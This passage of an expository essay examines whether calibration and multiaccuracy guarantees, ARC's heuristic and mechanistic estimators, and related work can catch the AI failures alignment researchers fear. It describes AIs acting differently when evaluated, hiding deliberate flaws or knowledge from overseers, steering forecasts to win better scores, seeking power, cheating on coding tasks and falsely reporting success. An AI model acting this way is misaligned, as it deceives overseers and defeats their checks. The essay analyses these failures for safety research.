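The condition doesn't penalize an estimator for arguments it hasn't been given. Suppose *X* is the digit for √101. Someone who has read the proof about √101 knows that the earlier estimate of 90 was too low by an expected 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the earlier estimate of *X*, 4.5, gives 2.25 instead of zero. This doesn't violate the condition, because the proof was not in Π when the estimator produced 90.

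Both properties are hard to use when searching for an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate, without improving its other estimates. The properties also concern the program's estimates of its own output, so they don't determine what its estimates of simple expressions should be.

### Borrowing multiaccuracy

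To avoid this self-reference, Christiano and colleagues replaced the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average over a distribution of similar problems. An estimator *f* is *X*-accurate if

average of (*Y* − *f*) × *X* = 0,

where the predictor *X* is some number that is easy to compute from the problem. An estimator is multiaccurate if this holds for every predictor in a chosen set. If *X* is 1 for cases in a group and 0 for all others, this is exact multiaccuracy on that group, as in the research on algorithmic fairness.

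Christiano and colleagues illustrate the definition with expressions of the form 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3*c*₂ has an error of 2*c*₁, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, so the estimator is *self-accurate*. But the average of 2*c*₁ × *c*₁ is 2, so anyone who looks at *c*₁ can predict the direction of the error. The table compares 3*c*₂ with other estimators.

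| Estimator | Error | Average error | Average of error × *c*₁ | Average of error × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*c*₂ | 2*c*₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2*c*₁ | 3*c*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2*c*₁ + 6*c*₂ | −3*c*₂ | 0 | 0 | −18 |
| 2*c*₁ + 3*c*₂ + 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The estimator 2*c*₁ passes all three checks although it ignores *c*₂, because *c*₂ is not on the list of predictors.

An estimator is *X*-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of *X* cannot lower its average squared error. The best multiple to add is the average of error × *X*, divided by the average of *X*². For the estimator 3*c*₂ and the predictor *c*₁, this multiple is 2, so the correction adds 2*c*₁ and reduces the squared error from 4 to 0. The repair algorithm for outcome indistinguishability makes the same kind of correction in small steps. Linear regression makes all the corrections at once by finding the weighted sum of the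 predictors that minimizes the squared error. This sum is always multiaccurate and self-accurate, so the remaining problem is to compute the weights.

### Two simple estimates that are hard to merge

Christiano and colleagues first tried this on the average product of *n* normal variables with mean zero. A theorem that Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. Divide the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs in each case, and add up the results. Four variables have three such pairings, so if *C*₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, the answer is

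*C*₁₂*C*₃₄ + *C*₁₃*C*₂₄ + *C*₁₄*C*₂₃.

Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings, and no known method computes the sum efficiently when *n* is large.

A natural estimate adds up only some of the pairings. For instance, someone could divide twenty variables into five blocks of four and include only pairings within the blocks. There are 243 of these, but their sum is easy to calculate because it is a product of five short sums like the one above. If the covariances are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, every such partial sum has an average error of zero and is self-accurate.

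Merging two partial sums is harder. Suppose there are four variables, and one argument covers the first and second pairings while another covers the second and third. Adding their partial sums counts the second pairing twice. Regression gives each partial sum a weight of 2/3, so the three pairings get total weights of 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. The errors on the two pairings in each argument then cancel on average.

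To find these weights, the estimator must know how many pairings the two arguments share. Christiano and colleagues prove that computing this number is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Their proof turns a formula into two sets of pairings, one representing the ways of making its variables true or false and the other representing the ways of satisfying its clauses. The number of pairings the sets share equals the number of solutions to the formula.

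This rules out an efficient method only for exact merges that are weighted sums. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other exact merge is efficient either. They also consider approximate merges, where

(average of (*Y* − *f*) × *X*)² ≤ ε² × (average of *X*²) × (average of *f*²).

An estimator can do this by sampling pairings from one argument and checking how many of them the other contains. This is efficient unless the arguments are nearly redundant. For example, the method may take exponentially long if two enormous sets differ by a single pairing. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would probably avoid this delay, but Christiano and colleagues expect the result might not be self-accurate. They leave open whether an efficient approximate merge exists in general.

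### Negative estimates for positive matrices

The second case study concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum with one term for each way of choosing entries so that each row and each column contributes exactly one. Each term is the product of the chosen entries. The permanent is like the determinant without the minus signs, but much harder to compute. A matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

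The presumption of independence leads to three estimates for an *n* × *n* matrix:

- The row estimate is *n*!/*n*^*n* times the product of the row sums. It ignores the requirement that the entries come from different columns.
- The column estimate is *n*!/*n*^*n* times the product of the column sums. It ignores the requirement that the entries come from different rows.
- The matrix estimate is *n*!/*n*^(2*n*) times the *n*th power of the sum of all entries. It ignores both requirements.

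When the matrix entries are independent standard normal numbers, regression gives an accurate way to merge the estimates. For 3 × 3 matrices, the merged estimate is about 0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × matrix estimate.

This merge can give absurd answers. If a matrix has 10 in one corner and 0.01 everywhere else, its permanent is about 0.002. The row and column estimates are also about 0.002, but the matrix estimate is 8.4, which makes the merged estimate −2.5. If every entry is 1, the permanent and all three estimates are 6, but the merged estimate is 8.7. The regression weights suit typical matrices from the distribution, which have both positive and negative entries.

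For matrices without negative entries, a more natural merge is row estimate × column estimate / matrix estimate. It multiplies the matrix estimate by one correction for the rows and another for the columns. When every entry is 1, it gives 6 × 6/6 = 6, and it is never negative for these matrices. But it is neither accurate on average nor self-accurate, because the accuracy conditions suit additive corrections rather than multiplicative ones.

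Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for the two original properties. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They still believe that some version of unpredictable errors is right, but had none that satisfied them.

### How far this counts against approximate guarantees

The #P-hardness result has little bearing on multicalibration, which always allows a tolerance. The repair algorithm doesn't need to compute how much two tests overlap, because it measures their advantages again after each correction. But this method doesn't carry over directly to sums of products or permanents. Forecasts lie between 0 and 1, which limits both the initial squared error and the number of repairs. Sums of products have no such limit, and for large problems nobody can compute the labels. It is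 therefore an open question whether approximate merges are efficient in general.

The negative permanents are also less of a problem for an approximate guarantee. A 5 × 5 matrix of independent normal numbers has no negative entries with probability 1/2²⁵, or about one in 34 million. An estimator could replace every negative estimate for these rare matrices with zero, just as the repair algorithm cuts off forecasts below 0, and the averages would hardly change. But for the same reason, an approximate guarantee over this distribution provides almost no protection for matrices with only positive entries.

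Christiano and colleagues would probably not accept this fix. They rejected a patch that gives the same estimate for every matrix without negative entries, because it ignores the information the three arguments give about the particular matrix. They want an estimator that handles each case sensibly, which no condition on averages can guarantee.

The objection about the distribution is stronger, and a tolerance doesn't help with it. An engineer who reviews code changes can average over the changes that arrive, but someone who wants to know how often one particular network fails has no natural collection of cases to average over. The estimates could be right on average over many networks and still be far off for this one.

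### Fixed tests, track records and arguments

Christiano and colleagues compare their goal with work that the computer scientist Boaz Barak published in 2015 and 2016. Barak asked whether an algorithm's estimates could seem reasonable to every observer in a broad class fixed in advance, much as outcome indistinguishability requires forecasts to pass every test in a class. A heuristic estimator has to account only for the arguments it receives. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this narrower goal might allow a much wider range of arguments.

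They also contrast their approach with logical induction, which gives more weight to forecasting programs that have done well so far. A heuristic estimator is supposed to reason from the arguments themselves, regardless of track record. In the example, the first three of the twenty digits are 5, 4 and 1. Someone who extrapolated from their average would predict a total of about 67. The heuristic estimator estimates 10 + 17 × 4.5 = 86.5, because the three proofs give no reason to change the estimate of 4.5 for each of the other seventeen digits.

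Because the estimator relies on the arguments it receives, whoever selects them can mislead it. Suppose a dishonest adviser submits proofs only for the nine digits that are 5 or higher. These digits add up to 60, so the estimate rises from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, even though every proof is correct and the true total is 78. Christiano and colleagues list such cherry-picking, perhaps by an adversary with limited computing power, as an unsolved problem. One idea is to penalize an argument for each computation it contains. This would favor short explanations in the search for good arguments, but a selective set of arguments could still mislead the estimator.

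In 2016, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a standard closer to multicalibration, the *optimal polynomial-time estimator*. This is an efficient program whose average squared error no other efficient program can beat by more than a negligible amount. The condition is essentially the same as requiring the program's errors to be uncorrelated with every efficient test.

To see why, suppose the true value *Y* and the estimate *P* lie between 0 and 1, and a test *S* takes values between −1 and 1. If the average of (*Y* − *P*) × *S* is ε, then *P* + ε*S* is also an efficient estimator, and its squared error is at least ε² lower than *P*'s. Conversely, if some efficient program *Q* has a squared error δ lower than *P*'s, then *Q* − *P* is an efficient test, and the average of (*Y* − *P*) × (*Q* − *P*) is at least δ/2.

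This definition allows small errors, so the hardness of exact merges doesn't count against it. But it still needs a distribution of questions, and an overseer can't run every efficient test.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The Center's earlier work had no benchmark for when an estimate was good enough, and random sampling provides one. The paper's *matching sampling principle* holds that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, a *mechanistic* estimator can predict the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but roughly it means that the estimator never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

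The practical motivation is estimating the probability of rare failures. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, which multiply to 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

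In the first version of the principle, the explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, the Center now requires the estimator to answer a family of questions about the network, and averages the squared error over a random choice of question. The new goal therefore includes a distribution, which the Center's researchers had wanted to avoid in 2024.

The Center reports mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling on several random problems, including estimating permanents of matrices whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method, which also works for counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

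In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend this to simple neural networks with random weights. Their algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any inputs through it. It describes the values in each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. It uses these *cumulants* to calculate those of the next layer, and continues until it reaches the output. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

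For a network of width *n* and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an average squared error of about ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and ε² no larger than about 1/*n*². In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

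The algorithm did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower.

Depth remains a problem for mechanistic estimators. The Center organized a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to estimate the average outputs of random networks. In the first phase, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, partly to give methods like that of Wu and colleagues a better chance. A participant's summary, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), describes a mechanistic estimator whose error at 32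 layers was 77% lower than that of Wu and colleagues' third-order method, but still 7.94 times that of a refined sampling method.

Trained networks are even harder, because training creates structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it and give this record to the estimator as an explanation. The estimator would have to rely on the explanation without checking it, because the principle doesn't require it to be checkable. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the Center's researchers, says the Center has yet to fully understand even one non-trivial case of this problem.

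### Whether any calibration condition survives

The theorems of Wu and colleagues limit the average squared error but don't separately require errors to be unpredictable. That idea is still used informally. According to the same personal account, many of the Center's algorithms build an estimate from terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a smart gambler with limited computing power would see no connection between them.

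An estimator with a small enough squared error is also approximately multiaccurate for all predictors at once, even those that nobody could compute. If the average squared error is at most ε², then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of error × *X* is at most ε times the square root of the average of *X*² for every predictor *X*.

A multiaccurate forecast can still have a large squared error, as a forecast of 50% for every coin toss does. Calibration conditions are most useful when nobody can make the squared error small, as with code faults that an AI cannot fully predict. Wu and colleagues can make this error small directly for wide, shallow networks with random weights. But their guarantee holds on average over random weights, and a trained network's weights are not random. Training may have selected a network for which the estimate is far too low.

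## Do these guarantees address the failures alignment researchers fear?

The guarantees limit average errors on cases that someone can check. Some of the failures alignment researchers fear are too rare to affect an average much, some begin only after the checking ends, and others never appear in the outcome labels. These failures can therefore occur even when the theorems hold and the forecasts pass every test.

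### Rare disasters

Suppose an AI gives each of 10,000 code changes a 0.98 probability of being safe, and 9,800 of them are safe. Its forecasts are calibrated. Most of the 200 unsafe changes contain ordinary bugs, but ten hide a deliberate flaw that could destroy the company's records.

Even a test that picks out exactly these ten changes has a tiny advantage. If it returns yes when a change is one of the ten and is labeled "safe", it returns yes at a rate of 0 on real labels and 0.001 × 0.98 = 0.00098 on simulated ones, so a guarantee with ε = 0.01 still holds. An engineer who had this test could refute the forecasts with labels for three of the ten changes, because if each had a 0.98 chance of being safe, all three would be unsafe only about eight times in a million. But the engineer doesn't know which group to look at. The original paper on multicalibration, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable)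 Masses* (2017), guarantees calibration only for large groups, and its algorithm takes longer as the smallest group shrinks.

A small average error can also lead to large losses. Suppose the AI separately forecasts whether each change hides a deliberate flaw, and always reports zero. The true rate is 0.001, so these forecasts also pass with ε = 0.01. If each flaw wastes a million hours of work and an inspection takes one hour, approving everything loses an average of 1,000 hours per change. Approving without inspection would make sense only if the rate were below one in a million. To establish that with 95% confidence, the engineer would need about three million labeled changes with no deliberate flaws.

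Paul Christiano separates such cases from ordinary ones in *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behavior over a long period. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control from people. Developers can then keep retraining a system on the decisions it actually faces. It may do badly for a while when conditions change, but it does little total harm while it adapts.

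Let ρ be the most that one decision can matter and *k* the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data. Christiano's goal is for the system's total utility over *T* decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision would then be at most a constant times ρ*k*/√*T*. If a decision can lose at most 10 hours and *k* is 1, this limit falls to 0.1 hours after about 10,000 decisions, ignoring the constant. If a decision can lose a million hours, it takes about 100 trillion decisions.

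Defensive forecasting achieves the same √*T* rate. Calibration guarantees help mainly in low-stakes situations. Christiano warns that low-stakes situations can be dangerous too, because things could get worse through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. A reader's review of Christiano's post argues that existing techniques have since largely solved the low-stakes problem. If so, calibration guarantees would mostly help where other methods already work.

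The best reply is to lower the stakes. A company can release each change to 1% of its customers first and keep backups so that it can undo the change. This makes ρ smaller and average guarantees more meaningful. These precautions don't help against a flaw designed to stay inactive until the change reaches everyone and the backups are gone.

### When conditions change

Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate, distrusts the assumption that good behavior in training will carry over to new situations. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model trained to answer factual questions and avoid racist statements. When its developers also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects a much larger change when AI systems surpass human abilities, because none of today's training data comes from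 such systems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalize better. Irving thought this might be true, but said developers rely on it too much.

A calibration guarantee gives some protection if the new cases resemble a group within the checked data. If that group made up a share *w* of the checked cases, its average error can be as large as ε/*w*, because a test's advantage shrinks with the size of its group. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the company switches entirely to a programming language that 5% of the checked changes used. The limit is then 0.2, so the forecasts could average 0.98 when the true rate is 0.78. If only 0.1% of the checked changes used that language, the limit is 10, which gives no protection because a probability cannot be off by more than 1.

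Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, prove a more general result. Let *c*(*x*) be how many times as common cases like *x* are under the new conditions as under the old ones. Then

average of (*y* − *p*(*x*)) over new cases = average of *c*(*x*) × (*y* − *p*(*x*)) over old cases.

The right-hand side has the same form as a multiaccuracy condition, with *c* as a weighted group, so the average forecast for the new cases is accurate within the usual tolerance α if *c* is in the collection of groups that the forecaster was checked on. If it isn't, the error also depends on how closely some function in the collection approximates *c*. Nobody has to know in advance which change will occur.

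In the earlier example, login changes made up 40% of the cases and had a forecast of 0.78, while the rest had a forecast of 0.98. If the share of login changes doubles to 80%, the average forecast falls to 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.82, which is correct as long as each kind of change stays as safe as before. A constant forecast of 0.9 would now be 8 percentage points too high.

Kim and colleagues tested multicalibration on two American health surveys. They trained models on one survey, in which 27.7% of participants died within 15 years, and used them to estimate the death rate in the other, which was 17.6%. An ordinary machine learning model was off by 1.11 percentage points and a multicalibrated version by 0.52. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the ordinary model was off by 6.03 points and the multicalibrated one by 1.76. A standard method that reweights the first survey's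 data to resemble the second was off by 2.37 points overall, even though it used information about who was in the second survey.

Kim and colleagues also showed that the choice of groups matters, in an experiment with voting data where they created artificial differences between the old and new populations. A forecaster that was multicalibrated using decision trees did well when the difference between the populations also followed a decision tree, but made considerable errors when it followed a smoother formula. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the theory to individual predictions and estimates of uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends it by giving conditions under which the forecasts stay approximately multicalibrated on the new cases.

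All of this assumes that the relationship between a case's recorded features and its outcome stays the same. An AI that behaves differently when checked can violate this assumption. If it also writes the code, it might write safe login changes during the evaluation and unsafe ones with the same recorded features afterward. Or its forecasts might depend on a sign that it is being evaluated, such as an artificial file name. If that sign appears in every checked case and never afterward, the new cases have no counterpart in the old data, so *w* is zero and ε/*w* gives no limit.

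An overseer can respond by randomly choosing cases from real use to audit, after the AI has committed to its code and forecasts. If the AI can't predict which cases the overseer will pick, it can't treat them differently. These audits catch common misbehavior quickly, but if the engineer inspects 5% of the 10,000 changes, the chance of finding at least one of the ten deliberate flaws is only about 40%.

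### Knowledge the AI doesn't report

Random audits help only if the auditor can recognize a bad outcome. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI whose actions are too complicated for people to judge. The AI controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the predicted video that looks best. But some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI must in some sense represent the theft, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show.

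The developers therefore train a *reporter*, an additional part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want a *direct translator*, which expresses the AI's own understanding in human terms. For example, the AI may represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". But training could produce a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. If people judge every training video correctly, both reporters get identical scores, like the two ways of judging code in Friedl and colleagues' example.

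Calibration tests can't separate an honest reporter from a human simulator either, and when people make mistakes, the tests favor the simulator. Suppose people watch 1,000 videos and conclude that the diamond is safe in 950. In 20 of those 950, a thief has taken the diamond and undetectably tampered with the camera. The human simulator reports a probability of 1 for the 950 and 0 for the rest. Its reports match every label, so no test can tell them apart from the labels, even with unlimited computing power and access to the reporter's code.

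The direct translator reports 0 for the 20 stolen diamonds. A test that returns yes when the forecast is 0 and the label is "safe" has an advantage of 0.02 against it. This exceeds ε = 0.01, so the direct translator fails, and the repair algorithm would start raising its forecasts for the stolen diamonds. The guarantee treats the labels as the truth, so it penalizes an AI for reporting correctly where the labelers were wrong.

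Friedl and colleagues' theorem rules out any guarantee of honesty from training on behavior alone, but many proposals instead examine how the reporter works. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal for recognizing a human simulator by comparing its computations with those of a model known to predict people's beliefs. This may be the best available reply to the theorem, but it relies on evidence from inside the model, which calibration theory doesn't supply. *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that the problem seems especially hard when the AI's concepts differ greatly from people's. In that case, people may not know what a correct translation would look like.

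Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a stronger standard, which requires an overseer, perhaps a person helped by debating AIs, to know everything useful that the AI knows. To define this, Christiano considers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the AI's computations. For example, someone could infer what a chess program believes about a position by assuming that it chooses moves to win.

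Suppose the overseer gives a code change a 0.98 probability of being safe, while the AI's computations imply 0.40. An outside observer learns both numbers. If the observer would now say anything lower than 0.98, the AI's computations contain information that the overseer missed. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the AI's if this never happens. Let *A*(*X*) be the overseer's estimate of a quantity *X*, and let Φ be any simple fact about the beliefs of the overseer and the AI. Christiano requires

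expected value of *X* given Φ = expected value of *A*(*X*) given Φ.

A universal overseer meets this condition against every computation it has to oversee. The condition resembles multicalibration, except that the groups can depend on what the AI believes but doesn't report. In the SmartVault, one such group is the set of videos where the AI's computations imply that the diamond is gone. A human simulator passes tests based on human labels but would fail a calibration test on this group.

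Nobody can check this stronger condition by counting, because the expected values are the observer's own. Meeting it shows only that the observer trusts the overseer, and another observer might disagree. Christiano also has no precise account of which ways of attributing beliefs are reasonable. He suggests several overseers that might meet the standard, including a human judge with debaters who can see the AI's internal values, but thinks all of them would need additional mechanisms.

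### Labels that reflect human mistakes

The SmartVault example assumes that the AI knows the truth, but errors in the labels can also mislead people when no AI is hiding anything. Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 AI-written research reports, but 60 of the approved reports are wrong. Forecasts of 0.9 are calibrated for approval but 6 percentage points too high for correctness. If all 60 errors are among 100 reports that use a statistical method the reviewers misunderstand, only 40% of those reports are correct. A test for that group would not reveal these errors, because the reviewers approved all 100 reports.

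In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) fear this outcome for a common plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. The plan depends on an "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. For example, people and AIs have to judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one. Human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the research to contain errors that nobody notices, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage it.

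Training can make these errors harder to find. Suppose an AI's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers notice 80. The developers then train the AI on the reviewers' approval until only 5 of the noticeable errors remain, while the 20 unnoticed ones are unaffected. The reports have improved, but reviewers now miss 80% of the remaining errors instead of 20%. Irving describes a similar effect in Go, where a program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work against that opponent and then loses badly to stronger players.

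AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that designs a test for secret plotting and names the file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite figures from AI companies on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures include only the failures that evaluators detected.

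Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion if someone treats them as independent when they are not. Suppose the odds that the next AI is safe start out even, and ten experiments each give a result that is twice as likely if it is safe as if it is not. If the results are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, so the probability that the AI is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption and would always succeed or fail together, they provide no more evidence than one experiment, and the probability that the AI is unsafe is 33%.

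Calibration tests that cover one experiment at a time can't detect this error, because each result may be exactly as informative as reported. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for AI research than for human research. Many copies of the same AI share training data and habits, and they can produce more papers than anyone can check for hidden connections.

The safety assessment itself has almost no track record. If developers produce one assessment for each new generation of AI, ten generations provide at most ten labels. Those labels could also be wrong, since an AI that successfully hides its goals would be labeled "safe". Science often recovers from bad judgments because later experiments expose them, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people might discover this mistake only after a dangerous system has been released.

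One partial remedy is to plant known errors in the reports and measure how many the reviewers find. This gives accurate labels for part of the data and can reveal which topics the reviewers handle badly, but people can only plant mistakes they already understand. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two broader options. Developers could train AIs on easier tasks and learn to predict how well the training carries over, or they could improve supervision by breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check. The researchers consider neither approach ready, partly because existing forms of debate don't handle correlated evidence well.

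### Forecasts that change the outcome

Perfect labels are not enough to judge a forecast that influences the outcome. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money, and a prediction of heavy traffic can lead drivers to avoid the road. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can remain correct after people react to it, but they did not show how to find one.

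Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an efficient algorithm can find multicalibrated forecasts even if people respond to them abruptly and in unknown ways. Defensive forecasting already works against an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast, so it also works when people react to the forecast. Perdomo proves that the forecasts from such a method can be combined into a single randomized forecaster. After *n* observations, its error on each test is about 1/√*n*, as it would be if forecasts didn't affect outcomes.

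But forecasts that pass all these tests can be as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and it passes every test that depends continuously on the forecast, to within any chosen margin of error. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 would reduce that error to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. Always forecasting 1 would do equally well by making the event 99% likely.

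Perdomo explains this by distinguishing stable forecasts from optimal ones. A forecast is *stable* if no alternative would have been more accurate on the outcomes that occurred, and *optimal* if no alternative would have been more accurate on the outcomes that the alternative itself would have caused. Multicalibration leads to stability. Perdomo argues that a good forecaster should go further and steer outcomes, since predictions about health or education are supposed to improve people's lives. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly notes that companies can do well either by predicting people's behavior or by pushing it in a more profitable direction.

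In AI alignment, steering is the danger. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study *oracle AI*, a proposed kind of AI that makes predictions but doesn't act on goals of its own. Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the published forecast is *p*, the probability of a run is

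*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

The table shows the consequences of several forecasts, including the AI's expected penalty under Brier's rule.

| Forecast | Probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each come true at the stated rate, so a calibration test would accept any of them, although 10% would be much better for the bank. Brier's rule gives its lowest penalty to a forecast of 100%, which is slightly inaccurate but makes a run almost certain. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore have a reason to destroy the bank by forecasting a run.

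Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this kind of problem in some situations. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never exactly honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For events with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that no such rule exists for three or more outcomes. Other training methods, including some that adjust forecasts to past outcomes without considering their influence, lead to approximately honest forecasts, but an honest forecast could still be the 90% one.

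Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that Perdomo's result closely parallels that of Oesterheld and colleagues. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds that a correct forecast may not exist, and that even if one does, the outcome may be undesirable. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), even perfectly multicalibrated forecasts may be useless to someone who needs a short list of outcomes that is very likely to contain the true one.

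One reply is to remove the forecast's influence on the outcome, for example by scoring the AI only on forecasts that nobody reads until the outcome is known. This works for questions such as next month's sales, but a forecast about a code change is useful only if someone reads it before deciding whether to approve the change. For such questions, an overseer can ask what would happen under each possible decision. Perdomo cites earlier work with Michael Kim in which the forecaster learns how outcomes depend on a limited set of decisions and then chooses the best one. To learn this, it needs examples of every decision, including some that an engineer would normally consider too risky.

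### From forecasts to actions

All the guarantees so far limit errors in estimates, but most of the harm that alignment researchers fear would come from what AI systems do. An AI can know exactly how likely its actions are to succeed and still have harmful goals, and well-calibrated estimates would help it achieve them. The guarantees also don't ensure that a system will use its best estimates in the overseer's interest.

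Irving mainly worries that AI systems will seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any long-term plan. Developers already train models to set useful intermediate goals and correct their own mistakes, and such a plan would need the same skills. Some researchers find it reassuring that training tasks last no more than a few weeks, so a model never gets rewarded for taking over the world. Irving rejects this argument because a plan lasting several years could consist of many tasks that each take less than a week. For the same reason, an overseer who checks a forecast for each task could find every task safe and still miss the plan.

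An overseer can turn part of this problem back into a forecasting problem by letting the AI act only when the forecast probability of serious harm is low enough. The AI's goals would then matter less, as long as the forecasts were reliable. But these harms may be rare and hard to recognize, and the AI that makes the forecasts may have an interest in getting its actions approved. As in the example of the 1,000 software systems, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can use its discretion to get unsafe proposals accepted.

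The value of average guarantees therefore depends on how hard an AI will look for cases they don't cover. In an October 2025 talk, written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any difference between what people asked for and what they meant, so protections have to work in the worst case. In "Basinland", alignment is a search for good training outcomes. Systems that start out close enough to good behavior tend to move closer to it, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin, and several imperfect methods together can be enough.

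Calibration guarantees would be much more useful in Basinland than in Adversaria. In Basinland, small average errors would do little harm, and a test that detects an error would show developers what to correct. In Adversaria, an AI would look for cases that make up a tiny share of the data, fall outside the chosen groups or fool the people who label them. Cryptographic results also imply that, under standard assumptions, a system can contain hidden behavior that no checker with much less computing power could detect.

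Irving says nobody knows which world is real, and that the answer may depend on how developers train and use AI. Resolution, the research organization he co-founded in 2026, wants principled reasons to expect that good behavior in controlled situations will continue in uncontrolled ones. One such reason could be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behavior sufficiently unlikely, given enough training and data. The proof would cover actions as well as estimates. According to Resolution, proofs of this kind exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It hopes to prove similar results under assumptions about the training process, and accepts that those assumptions may not strictly hold in practice.

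The table summarizes how far calibration guarantees reach for each failure.

| Failure | What the guarantee provides | What is missing | Best reply so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disasters | A small average error | Any useful limit on a few very costly cases | Make individual decisions less costly and easier to undo |
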